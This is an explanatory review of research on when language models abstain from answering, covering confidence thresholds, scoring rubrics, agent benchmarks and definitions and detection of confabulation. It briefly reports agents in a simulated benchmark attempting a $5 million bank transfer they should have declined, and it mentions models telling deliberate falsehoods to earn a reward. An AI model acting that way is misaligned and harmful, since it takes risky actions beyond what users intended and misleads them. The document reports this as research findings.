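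DeepSeek had almost the right switching point but applied it least consistently. According to its fitted curve, at 80% confidence it would abstain on 13% of questions when the stated threshold was 0% and answer 35% when the threshold was 100%. Its sampling temperature of 0.7 may explain part of this inconsistency, since the other models always took the most probable answer.

Gemma's result depends on a prompt selected for producing abstentions. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. The experimenters then tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that produced the most abstentions at a threshold of 100%.

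### Questions that nobody can answer

Every question in that study had a correct answer. AbstentionBench instead tests whether models abstain when no definite answer is possible. It combines 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones, and covers six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since training
- the answer depends on personal views
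- the background information lacks a necessary detail
- the user's intention is unclear

Kirichenko and colleagues created some of the items by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems. A model might then have to say how many apples are left without being told how many there were. The probability of a justified answer is close to 0, so even a very low threshold would require the model to abstain. If it answers anyway, it more likely failed to notice the missing information than applied a low threshold.

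The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. It ranged from nearly all on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost none on a set of medical questions. Wrongly abstaining on answerable questions was generally a smaller problem. Model size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters.

Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Reasoning versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B abstained 24% less on average than the original models. They often invented information missing from the question, and sometimes gave a definite final answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Longer reasoning raised their accuracy but generally lowered abstention further. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models had internal signs that a problem was unsolvable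 but did not explicitly abstain. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

### Agents that should stop

AgentAbstain tests 17 models available in May 2026 on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline the other, which differs in a single detail, such as a missing name, a broken tool or a "do not delete" label on a file. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores 0.

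Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 59.5% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. No other model passed more than 54%. On average, the models succeeded on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but abstained properly on only 59% of those they should have declined. In the tests where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the relevant information.

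Under Chow's rule, an agent should need more confidence to act when a mistake would do more harm. The models showed little sign of this. They abstained correctly on 58.5% of the tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of those that only requested information. Not every mistaken change does serious harm, but some tasks had very high stakes. Three models tried to make a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

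Liu and colleagues also calculated d′ and the criterion c, where a positive c again means a bias towards acting. The results for the two newest OpenAI models tested show why both measures are necessary. The abstention rates in the table can be calculated from d′ and c.

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.78 |
| c | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Abstained when it should have | 71% | 66% |
| Abstained when it should have acted | 21% | 9% |

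GPT-5.5 became better at distinguishing the two kinds of task, but it also needed stronger evidence before it abstained. Counting only correct abstentions would therefore make it look as if it had become worse at recognising when to stop. With the new d′ and the old criterion, it would have abstained on about 78% of the tasks it should have declined and 15% of those it should have carried out. The move towards acting is the more certain of the two changes, because the 95% intervals for c do not overlap, while those for d′ overlap slightly.

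DeepSeek's c also rose, from 0.49 in V3.2 to 0.76 in V4 Pro, but its discrimination (d′) barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.32.

A prompt can shift the criterion, c, towards abstention. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check each request and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Gemini 3 Flash had a strong bias towards acting, and the instruction lowered its c from 0.85 to 0.24 and raised the share of pairs it passed from 40% to 63%. Claude Opus 4.7 started with almost no bias (c = 0.01), and the same instruction lowered its c to −0.65. It then abstained on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%, and the share of pairs it passed fell from 59% to 51%.

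## Response to a stated threshold

A strict instruction made the agents in AgentAbstain more cautious, even on tasks they should have carried out. Following a threshold takes more precision, because the model must become more or less cautious by the right amount as the stated penalty for an error rises or falls.

### Putting the cost of an error in the prompt

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear how the grader will score errors and abstentions. With a closed rubric, the model has to guess. Their own rubric offers partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors, which creates the same incentive. To see why, take the penalty version, add L to every score, and divide by 1 + L:

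| | Right | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty version | 1 | 0 | −L |
| After adding L | 1 + L | L | 0 |
| After dividing by 1 + L | 1 | L / (1 + L) | 0 |

Neither step affects which choice has the higher average score. An error penalty of L is therefore equivalent to an abstention reward of t = L / (1 + L), which is also the threshold in Chow's rule. With L = 3, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so answering has the higher average score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

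Kalai and colleagues chose to reward abstention because that incentive is easier to understand. For t = 0.75, they add "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" to the prompt, along with a statement that an abstention counts as 75% correct. For t = 0, they instruct the model never to abstain. The scores below use the penalty version, in which a model that always abstains gets 0.

### Four frontier models

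In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models of the time, with t at 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. As t rose, the models abstained more in every case but one. The last column of the table uses published accuracy and error rates to estimate what each model would have scored at L = 9 with its replies to questions without a rubric.

| Model | L = 1 (t = 0.5) | L = 3 (t = 0.75) | L = 9 (t = 0.9) | L = 9, ordinary replies |
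|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.46 | −0.05 | −1.50 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | −0.31 | −1.34 | −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 0.22 | −0.17 | −1.19 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.20 | −1.01 | −2.3 |

The rubric helped, and for GPT-5 and Grok 4 it removed more than half of the loss at L = 9. But at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four models would still have scored higher by abstaining on every question. To break even at t = 0.9, a model must be right on 90% of the questions it answers. If the models got no more questions right than when the prompt ruled out abstaining, none of them was right on more than about 75% of the questions it answered.

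Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as strong overconfidence. A model with accurate confidence could also score negatively if it failed to compare that confidence with the threshold. The experiment did not measure confidence, so it can't distinguish these two explanations.

They also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Without a rubric, this check lowered accuracy for all four models, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, for example. With the rubric, it raised every model's score at every penalty, and GPT-5's score at L = 1 rose from 0.18 to 0.30. At t = 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model instead picked the better of its two answers. Developers would therefore reject the check if they looked only at accuracy but adopt it if they used open rubrics.

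### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, set a harder task called RiskEval. Their prompt gave only the points for each outcome, and the model had to work out the threshold from them. The penalties ran from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to thresholds from 9% to 99%. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, either abstained or gave an answer with a stated confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K.

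The penalty had almost no effect on how often the models abstained, on their accuracy or on their stated confidence. A second prompt, which instructed them to abstain if their confidence was too low, also made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to abstain. They kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence in it was at least L / (1 + L), and otherwise counted it as an abstention. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The scores are divided by 1 + L, so a model that answered every question incorrectly would score between −0.9 and −1.

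| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

All ten models improved with the outside threshold, but none scored above 0. Almost any rule that makes a model abstain more will raise its score on questions this hard, so the improvement is weak evidence that stated confidence identifies which questions to skip. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right more often, the gains averaged over all penalties were smaller, between 0.02 and 0.16.

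The study also measured how often each model's decision to answer or abstain was consistent with its stated confidence. At these high penalties, the rate was 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 49% for Qwen3-Next. Qwen3-Next probably did better because it was more overconfident. A penalty of 10 sets the threshold at 91%, so a model that usually states higher confidence than that can answer nearly every question and remain consistent.

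### Rewards matter more than penalties

Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. They tested GPT-5 mini on PopQA questions and told it the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention. After each abstention they asked for a best guess, which showed whether the withheld answer would have been right. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one loses P and an abstention earns A, answering has an expected score at least as high as abstaining when q, the probability that the answer is right, satisfies q ≥ (A + P) / (R + P).

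| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best threshold | Answered | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 48% | 10% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 75% | 40% | 6% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 69% | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% | 78% | 32% |

The "Answered" column follows from the other published rates. (The paper prints 56% for the first row, which appears to belong to a different prompt.)

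Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 had almost no effect, which agrees with the RiskEval results for the same model. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but not large enough, since GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining guaranteed 40 points and a correct answer earned only one. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same factor changed very little, as it should, because the best threshold stays the same.

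A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain, with no points, could have an even larger effect. Llama 3 8B then answered 0.2% of the questions and GPT-5 mini answered 29%, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70%.

### One line of wording

A model can therefore abstain much more under a scoring rule even if the numbers in the rule have no effect on it. Moon tested this by changing the wording and the threshold separately. The study covers 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in its training) from three stages of post-training in four open model families (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The models have 3 to 8 billion parameters. Half the questions came from PopQA and half from the trivia set TriviaQA.

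Moon used Kalai and colleagues' rubric with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows average abstention rates.

| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rubric | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention sharply, with or without a threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, so the models answered slightly more often when the required certainty was higher.

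Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

The line names a way to abstain and limits the reply to a few words. Naming a way to abstain seems to matter more. When Moon replaced the line with a request for a reply of a few words, average abstention at the 75% threshold fell to 9%. A line that permitted the reply "I don't know" but stated no threshold produced 55% abstention. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced 35% and 10% abstention, so changing the wording had a larger effect than changing the threshold from 50% to 90%.

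### Decisions that contradict each other

An average can hide inconsistent decisions on individual questions. If a model's confidence in an answer does not depend on the threshold in the prompt, and it follows the rule and skips a question at 50%, it must also skip that question at 75%. With the original rubric, Moon's checkpoints broke this requirement on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. The models may not have been ignoring the threshold entirely, because a higher number in the prompt could itself change a model's confidence, and some decisions may be so close that any change in wording could tip them.

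With the "I abstain" line, contradictions fell to 2% of questions, but a model that skips nearly every question has few chances to contradict itself. Skipping that many would follow the rule if the model's confidence were below 50% on almost every question, but other measures of confidence make this less plausible. Nine of the 12 checkpoints stated 90% confidence or more for at least 84% of their answers. Their P(True) values, after correction against graded answers, were above 50% on 46% of the questions, and about 71% of those answers were right.

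### When the prompt supplies the probability

A model may fail to follow a threshold because it can't judge its own chance of being right. To remove that difficulty, Moon showed each checkpoint one of its earlier answers and stated the probability that the answer was correct, from 20% to 95%. Moon then added the scoring rule and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model only had to compare two numbers.

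Moon scored the responses so that 0 means the threshold has no effect and 1 means exact compliance. The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. This score is strict, since a model with thresholds in the right places would get only about 0.22 if its decisions changed gradually around them. The fitted switching points for two released models show more detail:

| Stated threshold | OLMo 3 switches at | Tulu 3 switches at |
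|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 11% |
| 75% | 64% | 7% |
| 90% | 68% | 5% |

OLMo 3's switching point moved in the right direction, but only about a third as far as it should have. Tulu 3 tended to give the answer even when the prompt stated a 20% chance that it was right. Tulu 3's P(True) for the answer affected its choice about as much as the supplied probability did, so it may not have treated the supplied number as correct.

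When the prompt mentioned a quiz question but did not show one, the average score rose to 0.18, and two Tulu 3 checkpoints reached about 0.5. These models could therefore compare the numbers to some extent, but mostly failed to when shown a real answer. Among the larger models, Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 with its own answers and supplied probabilities, but when it relied on its own confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

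### Applying the threshold from outside

Another option is to apply the threshold outside the model, as Wang and colleagues did with stated confidence and Moon did with P(True). Moon had each checkpoint answer every question, and a program released an answer only if its P(True) was above the threshold. Raw P(True) was too inaccurate for this, so Moon first used graded answers to convert each value into the accuracy usually observed at that value.

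| Threshold | Answered, "I abstain" line | Answered, outside threshold | Score, "I abstain" line | Score, outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.05 | 0.01 |

With the outside threshold, a model never answers more questions as the threshold rises, but it can still score poorly. P(True)'s advantage was clear at a threshold of 50%, uncertain at 75% and small at 90%. It probably came from answering more questions rather than choosing them better, because P(True) was not clearly more accurate when Moon compared equal numbers of answers.

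The conversion also has to suit the questions, because the same P(True) value corresponded to higher accuracy on TriviaQA than on PopQA. When Moon based the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA at a threshold of 75%, the program released 29% of the answers and scored −0.26, which means only about half of the released answers were right. A conversion based on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but still useful. It scored 0.28 at a threshold of 50%, against 0.08 for the "I abstain" line.

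### Training a model to follow thresholds

Moon also tried to train the behaviour into the released OLMo 3 model, using 2,276 TriviaQA questions. The training examples gave an answer when the corrected P(True) was above the stated threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise. One version was trained with thresholds of 50% and 90%, and a later version with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The table compares the number of questions each version answered with the number answered under the outside rule that supplied the training targets.

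| Stated threshold | 30% | 50% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on two thresholds | 17% | 31% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Trained on four thresholds | 64% | 27% | 19% | 5% | 0% |
| Outside rule | 68% | 36% | 27% | 10% | 1% |

The version trained on two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, when it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, including at unseen thresholds. This version also beat always abstaining at the unseen thresholds of 40% and 60%, though not at 75%. It failed a test Moon had set in advance, mainly because its decisions did not match the outside rule closely enough at the new thresholds. A model could fail that test and still follow thresholds well, so the result is more encouraging than the failure suggests. However, it comes from a single training run, which also used 50% more examples.

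How often both versions answered depended on the wording of the prompt. When asked to reply in a few words, they answered about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%. When the prompt stated the rule as a point penalty, the version trained on two thresholds answered between 32% and 42% of questions, and it did not answer less often when the penalty was higher.

Training OLMo 3 to state its confidence more accurately failed more clearly. In two of three runs, it learned to report 29% confidence for almost every answer. Qwen2.5-7B responded better to both kinds of training. After training on the two thresholds, it scored 0.09 at the unseen threshold of 75%, up from −0.05, again in a single run. It may have done better because it had more examples of answering to learn from. At the 90% threshold, 29% of its training examples called for an answer, compared with only 3% of OLMo 3's. Moon also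 cites earlier work in which models that were each trained for a single penalty beat a threshold applied outside the model when penalties were high, while one model trained to handle different penalties responded only weakly to them.

### Why the results differ

Moon used the same rubric as Kalai and colleagues, so the rubric's wording can't explain why the frontier models responded to the stated threshold and the small open models did not. The questions probably don't explain it either, since none of the four released small models clearly abstained more at a 90% threshold than at 75% on 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified.

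That leaves the models themselves, which differ in size and training. Size alone doesn't seem to make a model respond to the threshold, since OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters abstained on 40% of questions at a threshold of 50% and on 37% at 90%. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to be enough either, since the two thinking models in RiskEval were as unresponsive as the rest. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 abstained on 35% of questions at 75% and 38% at 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

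Prompt wording could explain why the RiskEval models responded less than the frontier models. Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold in the prompt, while Wang and colleagues left the model to work it out from the penalty. Moon's supplied-probability test shows that small models struggle to compare two numbers, and having to work out the threshold first can only make that harder. But RiskEval mostly used smaller or cheaper models than the four frontier ones, so the difference could again come from the models. Kumaran and colleagues, who also stated the threshold in the prompt, found that larger models abstained more as it rose, but with large departures from the rule.

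GPT-5 mini's strong response to an abstention reward seems to conflict with Moon's results, because t in that rubric is also a reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that offering any reward may matter more than its size. Zong and colleagues saw a large change when the reward rose from 0.4 to 40, but varying t between 0 and 1 cannot produce such a contrast.

An abstention rate that stays the same across thresholds may mean that the model ignores them or that its confidence never falls between them. A model that is 95% confident in every answer, for example, should answer every question at thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A fair test therefore needs questions on which the model's confidence falls between the thresholds, or a separate measure of confidence for each answer. None of these studies varied the models, the wording and the questions together, so how much each affects the results remains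 uncertain.

### Thresholds that nobody states

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question. A model could do well when the prompt states the scoring rule and still guess freely in ordinary use. It could also do badly on such prompts but have a sensible threshold when none is stated.

In ordinary use, the model has to judge for itself how much harm an error would do. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, an invented capacity limit for an elevator does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. A closed rubric with suitable scores for each question could test this judgement, though choosing those scores is hard. The agents in AgentAbstain showed little sign of such judgement.

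Open rubrics are still useful for comparing models, because a closed rubric can penalise a model for guessing wrong about how the grader scores abstentions. They also matter to anyone who deploys a model and can write its standing instructions, which is the use Zong and colleagues designed their prompts for. The implicit threshold and the response to a stated one are best treated as separate dispositions and measured separately.

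### What to report

An abstention rate at a single threshold is not enough to show that a model follows the rule. Moon also requires checking whether the model's decisions respond consistently to the threshold, and how the questions it answers compare with those selected by a confidence measure at the same abstention rate. The results for the released OLMo 3 model show why all three checks are needed. These results use the original rubric unless stated otherwise.

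| What to report | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|
| Abstention with no threshold, and at 50%, 75% and 90% | 12%, 80%, 70%, 68% |
| The same with the "I abstain" line | 58%, 97%, 97%, 98% |
| Questions skipped at one threshold and answered at a higher one | 40% |
| Right answers withheld, compared with abstaining equally often where P(IK) is lowest | 3.6 more per 100 abstentions |
| Score at 75%, where always abstaining gives 0 | −0.23 |
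| Abstention at 75% according to two graders | 70% and 62% |

The fall from 80% to 68% and the contradictory decisions show that OLMo 3 does not follow the rule, although the jump from 12% to 80% alone would suggest that it does. The score can't replace these figures. On the SimpleQA Verified questions at the 75% threshold, OLMo 3 scored −0.36, close to GPT-5's −0.31 on the original SimpleQA, but it answered only 24 of 200 questions, all incorrectly.

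The report should also give the exact prompt and explain how the grader identified abstentions. In Moon's study, a language model graded the whole reply, while a simpler program searched the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know". The two methods gave similar abstention rates for OLMo 3. But for a version of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning alone, the language model counted 20% of replies as abstentions and the program counted 1%.

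## Confabulation and other kinds of error

OLMo 3's 24 wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified may have included invented answers, misconceptions from the training text, and slips on facts the model gets right when the question is worded differently. Many researchers call invented answers "confabulations", a term from psychiatry, but they disagree about which errors the term covers.

### Four definitions

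In psychiatry, confabulation is a symptom in which a patient produces false memories without meaning to deceive. According to StatPearls, a medical reference, it is nicknamed "honest lying" because the patient believes the statement. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory loss after frontal brain damage. He correctly reports that he is married with four children, but says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he says that he adopted them, which is also false.

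Provoked confabulation occurs in reply to a direct question, while spontaneous confabulation occurs without prompting. StatPearls gives a provoked example in which a patient asked to name the 44th US president gives a wrong answer instead of saying "I don't know". The provoked form is the most like a chatbot's wrong answer. Clinicians can measure it with the Confabulation Battery, which *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* mentions, much as researchers test a model.

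*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, a number that determines which tokens the software picks. In the paper's example, a model sometimes names the target of the drug sotorasib correctly, as KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly, as KRAS G12D. The definition excludes consistent errors learned from bad training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, because these have different causes.

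Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead ask whether the model can get the answer right under any other conditions. They put each question to the model in up to 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which adds information. If the original answer was wrong, they give the question one of three labels:

- semantic illusion, if the model answers correctly under at least one condition
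- expressed uncertainty, if it never answers correctly but expresses doubt at least once
- confabulation, if it gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt under every condition

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The US standards body NIST uses "confabulation" most broadly. Its 2024 risk profile for generative AI defines it as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. The definition also covers output that departs from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier statements.

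*ReFACT* (2025) uses "confabulation" for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual errors. In *Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) define it as an impulse to arrange the available information into a consistent story, even when there are too few details to do so.

The two research definitions are nearly opposite, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. The changing answer about sotorasib is a confabulation by Farquhar and colleagues' definition, but the model sometimes gets it right, which makes it a semantic illusion by Kim and colleagues' definition. A wrong answer that never changes is a confabulation only by Kim and colleagues' definition.

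### Seven hard cases

The table applies each definition to seven kinds of reply. The clinical column shows only whether the reply fills a gap as a patient's might, regardless of belief.

| Reply | Clinical sense | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different wrong birthday each time | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless some condition produces the right date or an expression of doubt | Yes |
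| A common misconception, repeated every time | No | No | Yes, if no condition corrects it | Yes |
| A guess that happens to be right | Usually no | No | No | No |
| An invented expansion of "PGGB" | Yes | If it varies | Only if there is a reference answer | Yes, if false |
| A fabricated citation with "I think" | Probably | If it varies | No, if "I think" counts as doubt | Unclear |
| Fiction written on request | No | No | No | No |
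| A deliberate falsehood | No | No | Possibly | Yes |

The clearest case of confabulation comes from a test in which OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. The model answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which were wrong.

Whether a question counts as a semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' study depends partly on luck. Three instructions, 30 paraphrases and five sampling settings make 450 combinations. If a model guessed at random among 365 dates each time, it would have about a 71% chance (1 − (364/365)⁴⁵⁰) of guessing correctly at least once, which would make the question count as a semantic illusion. Real guesses are less varied. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma 3 12B answered 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 3.1 8B answered 13%, far more than guessing dates at random would produce. But luck could explain such figures on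 questions with only a few plausible answers.

The choice of instructions matters even more. When none of them mentioned uncertainty, 36% of the wrongly answered questions counted as confabulations. Adding an instruction that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know" reduced the share to 4%, with nearly all of the reclassified questions counted as expressed uncertainty instead. The answers to the original questions were the same under both schemes, so a user who asked those questions would still have received the invented answers. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the labels as diagnostics that depend on the test conditions, not as intrinsic properties of a model.

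A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia may have learned a common mistake. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) call a model misinformed rather than confabulating when its error comes from the training data. But they call the answer "two" to the Moses question a confabulation, although Kim and colleagues use that question to illustrate semantic illusion.

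Most clinicians define confabulations as false, whereas philosophers also count some answers that are correct by luck. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, cites a patient who has no access to his life history but happens to state his age correctly. Bernecker argues that this reply is still a confabulation because it does not depend in the right way on an earlier representation of the fact. The equivalent test for a model would be whether its answer would have differed if the training text had given a different fact.

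An invented expansion of "PGGB" is hard to check because some organisation may actually use it. Kim and colleagues' test requires a reference answer, which an acronym given without context may not have.

The citation is hedged, so whether it counts as a confabulation may depend on how much confidence a confabulation needs. Confabulating patients have "a great feeling of rightness", according to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*. Kim and colleagues class "I am not sure but maybe…" as expressed uncertainty. The citation's "I think" is a weaker hedge, and its journal title and page numbers suggest that the writer has looked the reference up. Farquhar and colleagues' definition doesn't require confidence, so the hedge doesn't affect whether the citation meets it.

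Fiction is not confabulation because it makes no claim about the world, although a model asked for a story will invent different details each time. Neither the clinical definition of confabulation nor Farquhar and colleagues' covers deliberate falsehoods, such as those told to earn a reward. Kim and colleagues assign labels without considering motive, so a deliberate falsehood told under every condition would count as a confabulation.

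### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed a test for arbitrary answers that doesn't require knowing the right one. It has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They used ten samples.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, as "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. A second language model, GPT-3.5, judged entailment.
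3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings.

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log₂ P(group)

In the simpler "discrete" version, P(group) is the group's share of the answers. The main version adds up the length-adjusted token probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The two versions performed about equally well.

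Suppose that ten replies to the birthday question fall into four groups:

| Meaning | Replies | Share | −share × log₂ share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July (worded in three ways) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.529 |
| 15 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.521 |
| 1 January | 2 | 0.2 | 0.464 |
| 9 October | 1 | 0.1 | 0.332 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 1.846 |

The semantic entropy is about 1.85 bits. It would be 0 if all ten replies gave the same date, however they worded it, and 3.32 if they gave ten different dates. If the six replies that didn't give 3 July all gave different dates, sample agreement for 3 July would stay at 0.4, but semantic entropy would rise to 2.52. A developer can choose an entropy cut-off above which the system abstains or warns the user.

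The grouping step can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year alone does not entail the day, so the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

### Detection results and later work

In 2024, the team tested semantic entropy on six Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which newer models have since replaced. The five question sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning, 0.698 for P(True), and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

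These scores measure how well the method detects wrong answers of every kind, because nobody had labelled which errors were arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues therefore describe them as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations were a major part of the errors, since semantic entropy beat a classifier that could in principle detect other kinds of error too. That inference is weaker, because the classifier may just have been a poor detector.

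For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 lesser-known people into 150 factual claims. They wrote questions that each claim would answer, sampled three new answers to each question, and calculated the discrete version over those answers and the original claim. This also beat P(True) and simply asking the model to judge the claim. However, once the least certain 20% of claims were removed, P(True) gave slightly higher accuracy on the rest.

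Researchers have continued to develop measures of this type, for instance in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. Their main practical drawback is the computation they require. According to Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, multi-sample methods need 5 to 20 generations per question. Marín proposes comparing numerical representations of the question and a single answer instead. To test this, Marín had a non-expert answer questions from memory without knowing the answers, a human version of provoked confabulation.

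Kim and colleagues tested 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Seven of the methods estimate uncertainty. When no instruction used for labelling invited doubt, these seven missed an average of 34% of confabulations and 36% of semantic illusions. When an instruction that invited doubt was included, they missed an average of 50% of the few questions still labelled as confabulations, though individual methods varied widely. Confabulations were much harder to correct. With the original labels, the seven methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside information corrected about 20% of confabulations.

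Part of this gap is unsurprising, since a semantic illusion is defined as an error that some change of conditions can correct. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods saw only the original question, not the paraphrases used for labelling. That rules out direct leakage, but errors may still be easier to correct, by any method, on questions that the model sometimes answers correctly.

### Why consistent errors escape

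If all ten samples say "Sydney", they form one group with a share of 1, and semantic entropy is −1 × log₂ 1 = 0. Ten samples of "Canberra" also produce 0, so no cut-off can separate the wrong answer from the right one, and taking more samples would not help. Farquhar acknowledged this in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Marín's single-answer method cannot tell the two answers apart either, because it compares only topic and wording, and "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit the question equally well in both.

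A model can make the same error consistently without having a misconception. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it might still answer 1 January every time because that date is more probable than any other. The answer would have no basis, but the semantic entropy would be 0. Semantic entropy can also be high when every answer is correct, if the question has many right answers. For example, ten replies to "Name a Dutch footballer" could name ten different players.

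### The dispute over the word

The main argument for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" is that "hallucination" describes perception. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences to mistake for reality, and that "confabulation" better describes making things up. De Boer and colleagues agree about text models, but prefer "hallucination" for speech recognition systems, which sometimes transcribe words nobody spoke. Sui and colleagues add that "confabulation" is more considerate towards people with mental illness and does not suggest malicious intent.

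The term "hallucination" has also become very broad. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with the word in the title, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 researchers who had been first authors on such papers. Of these, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

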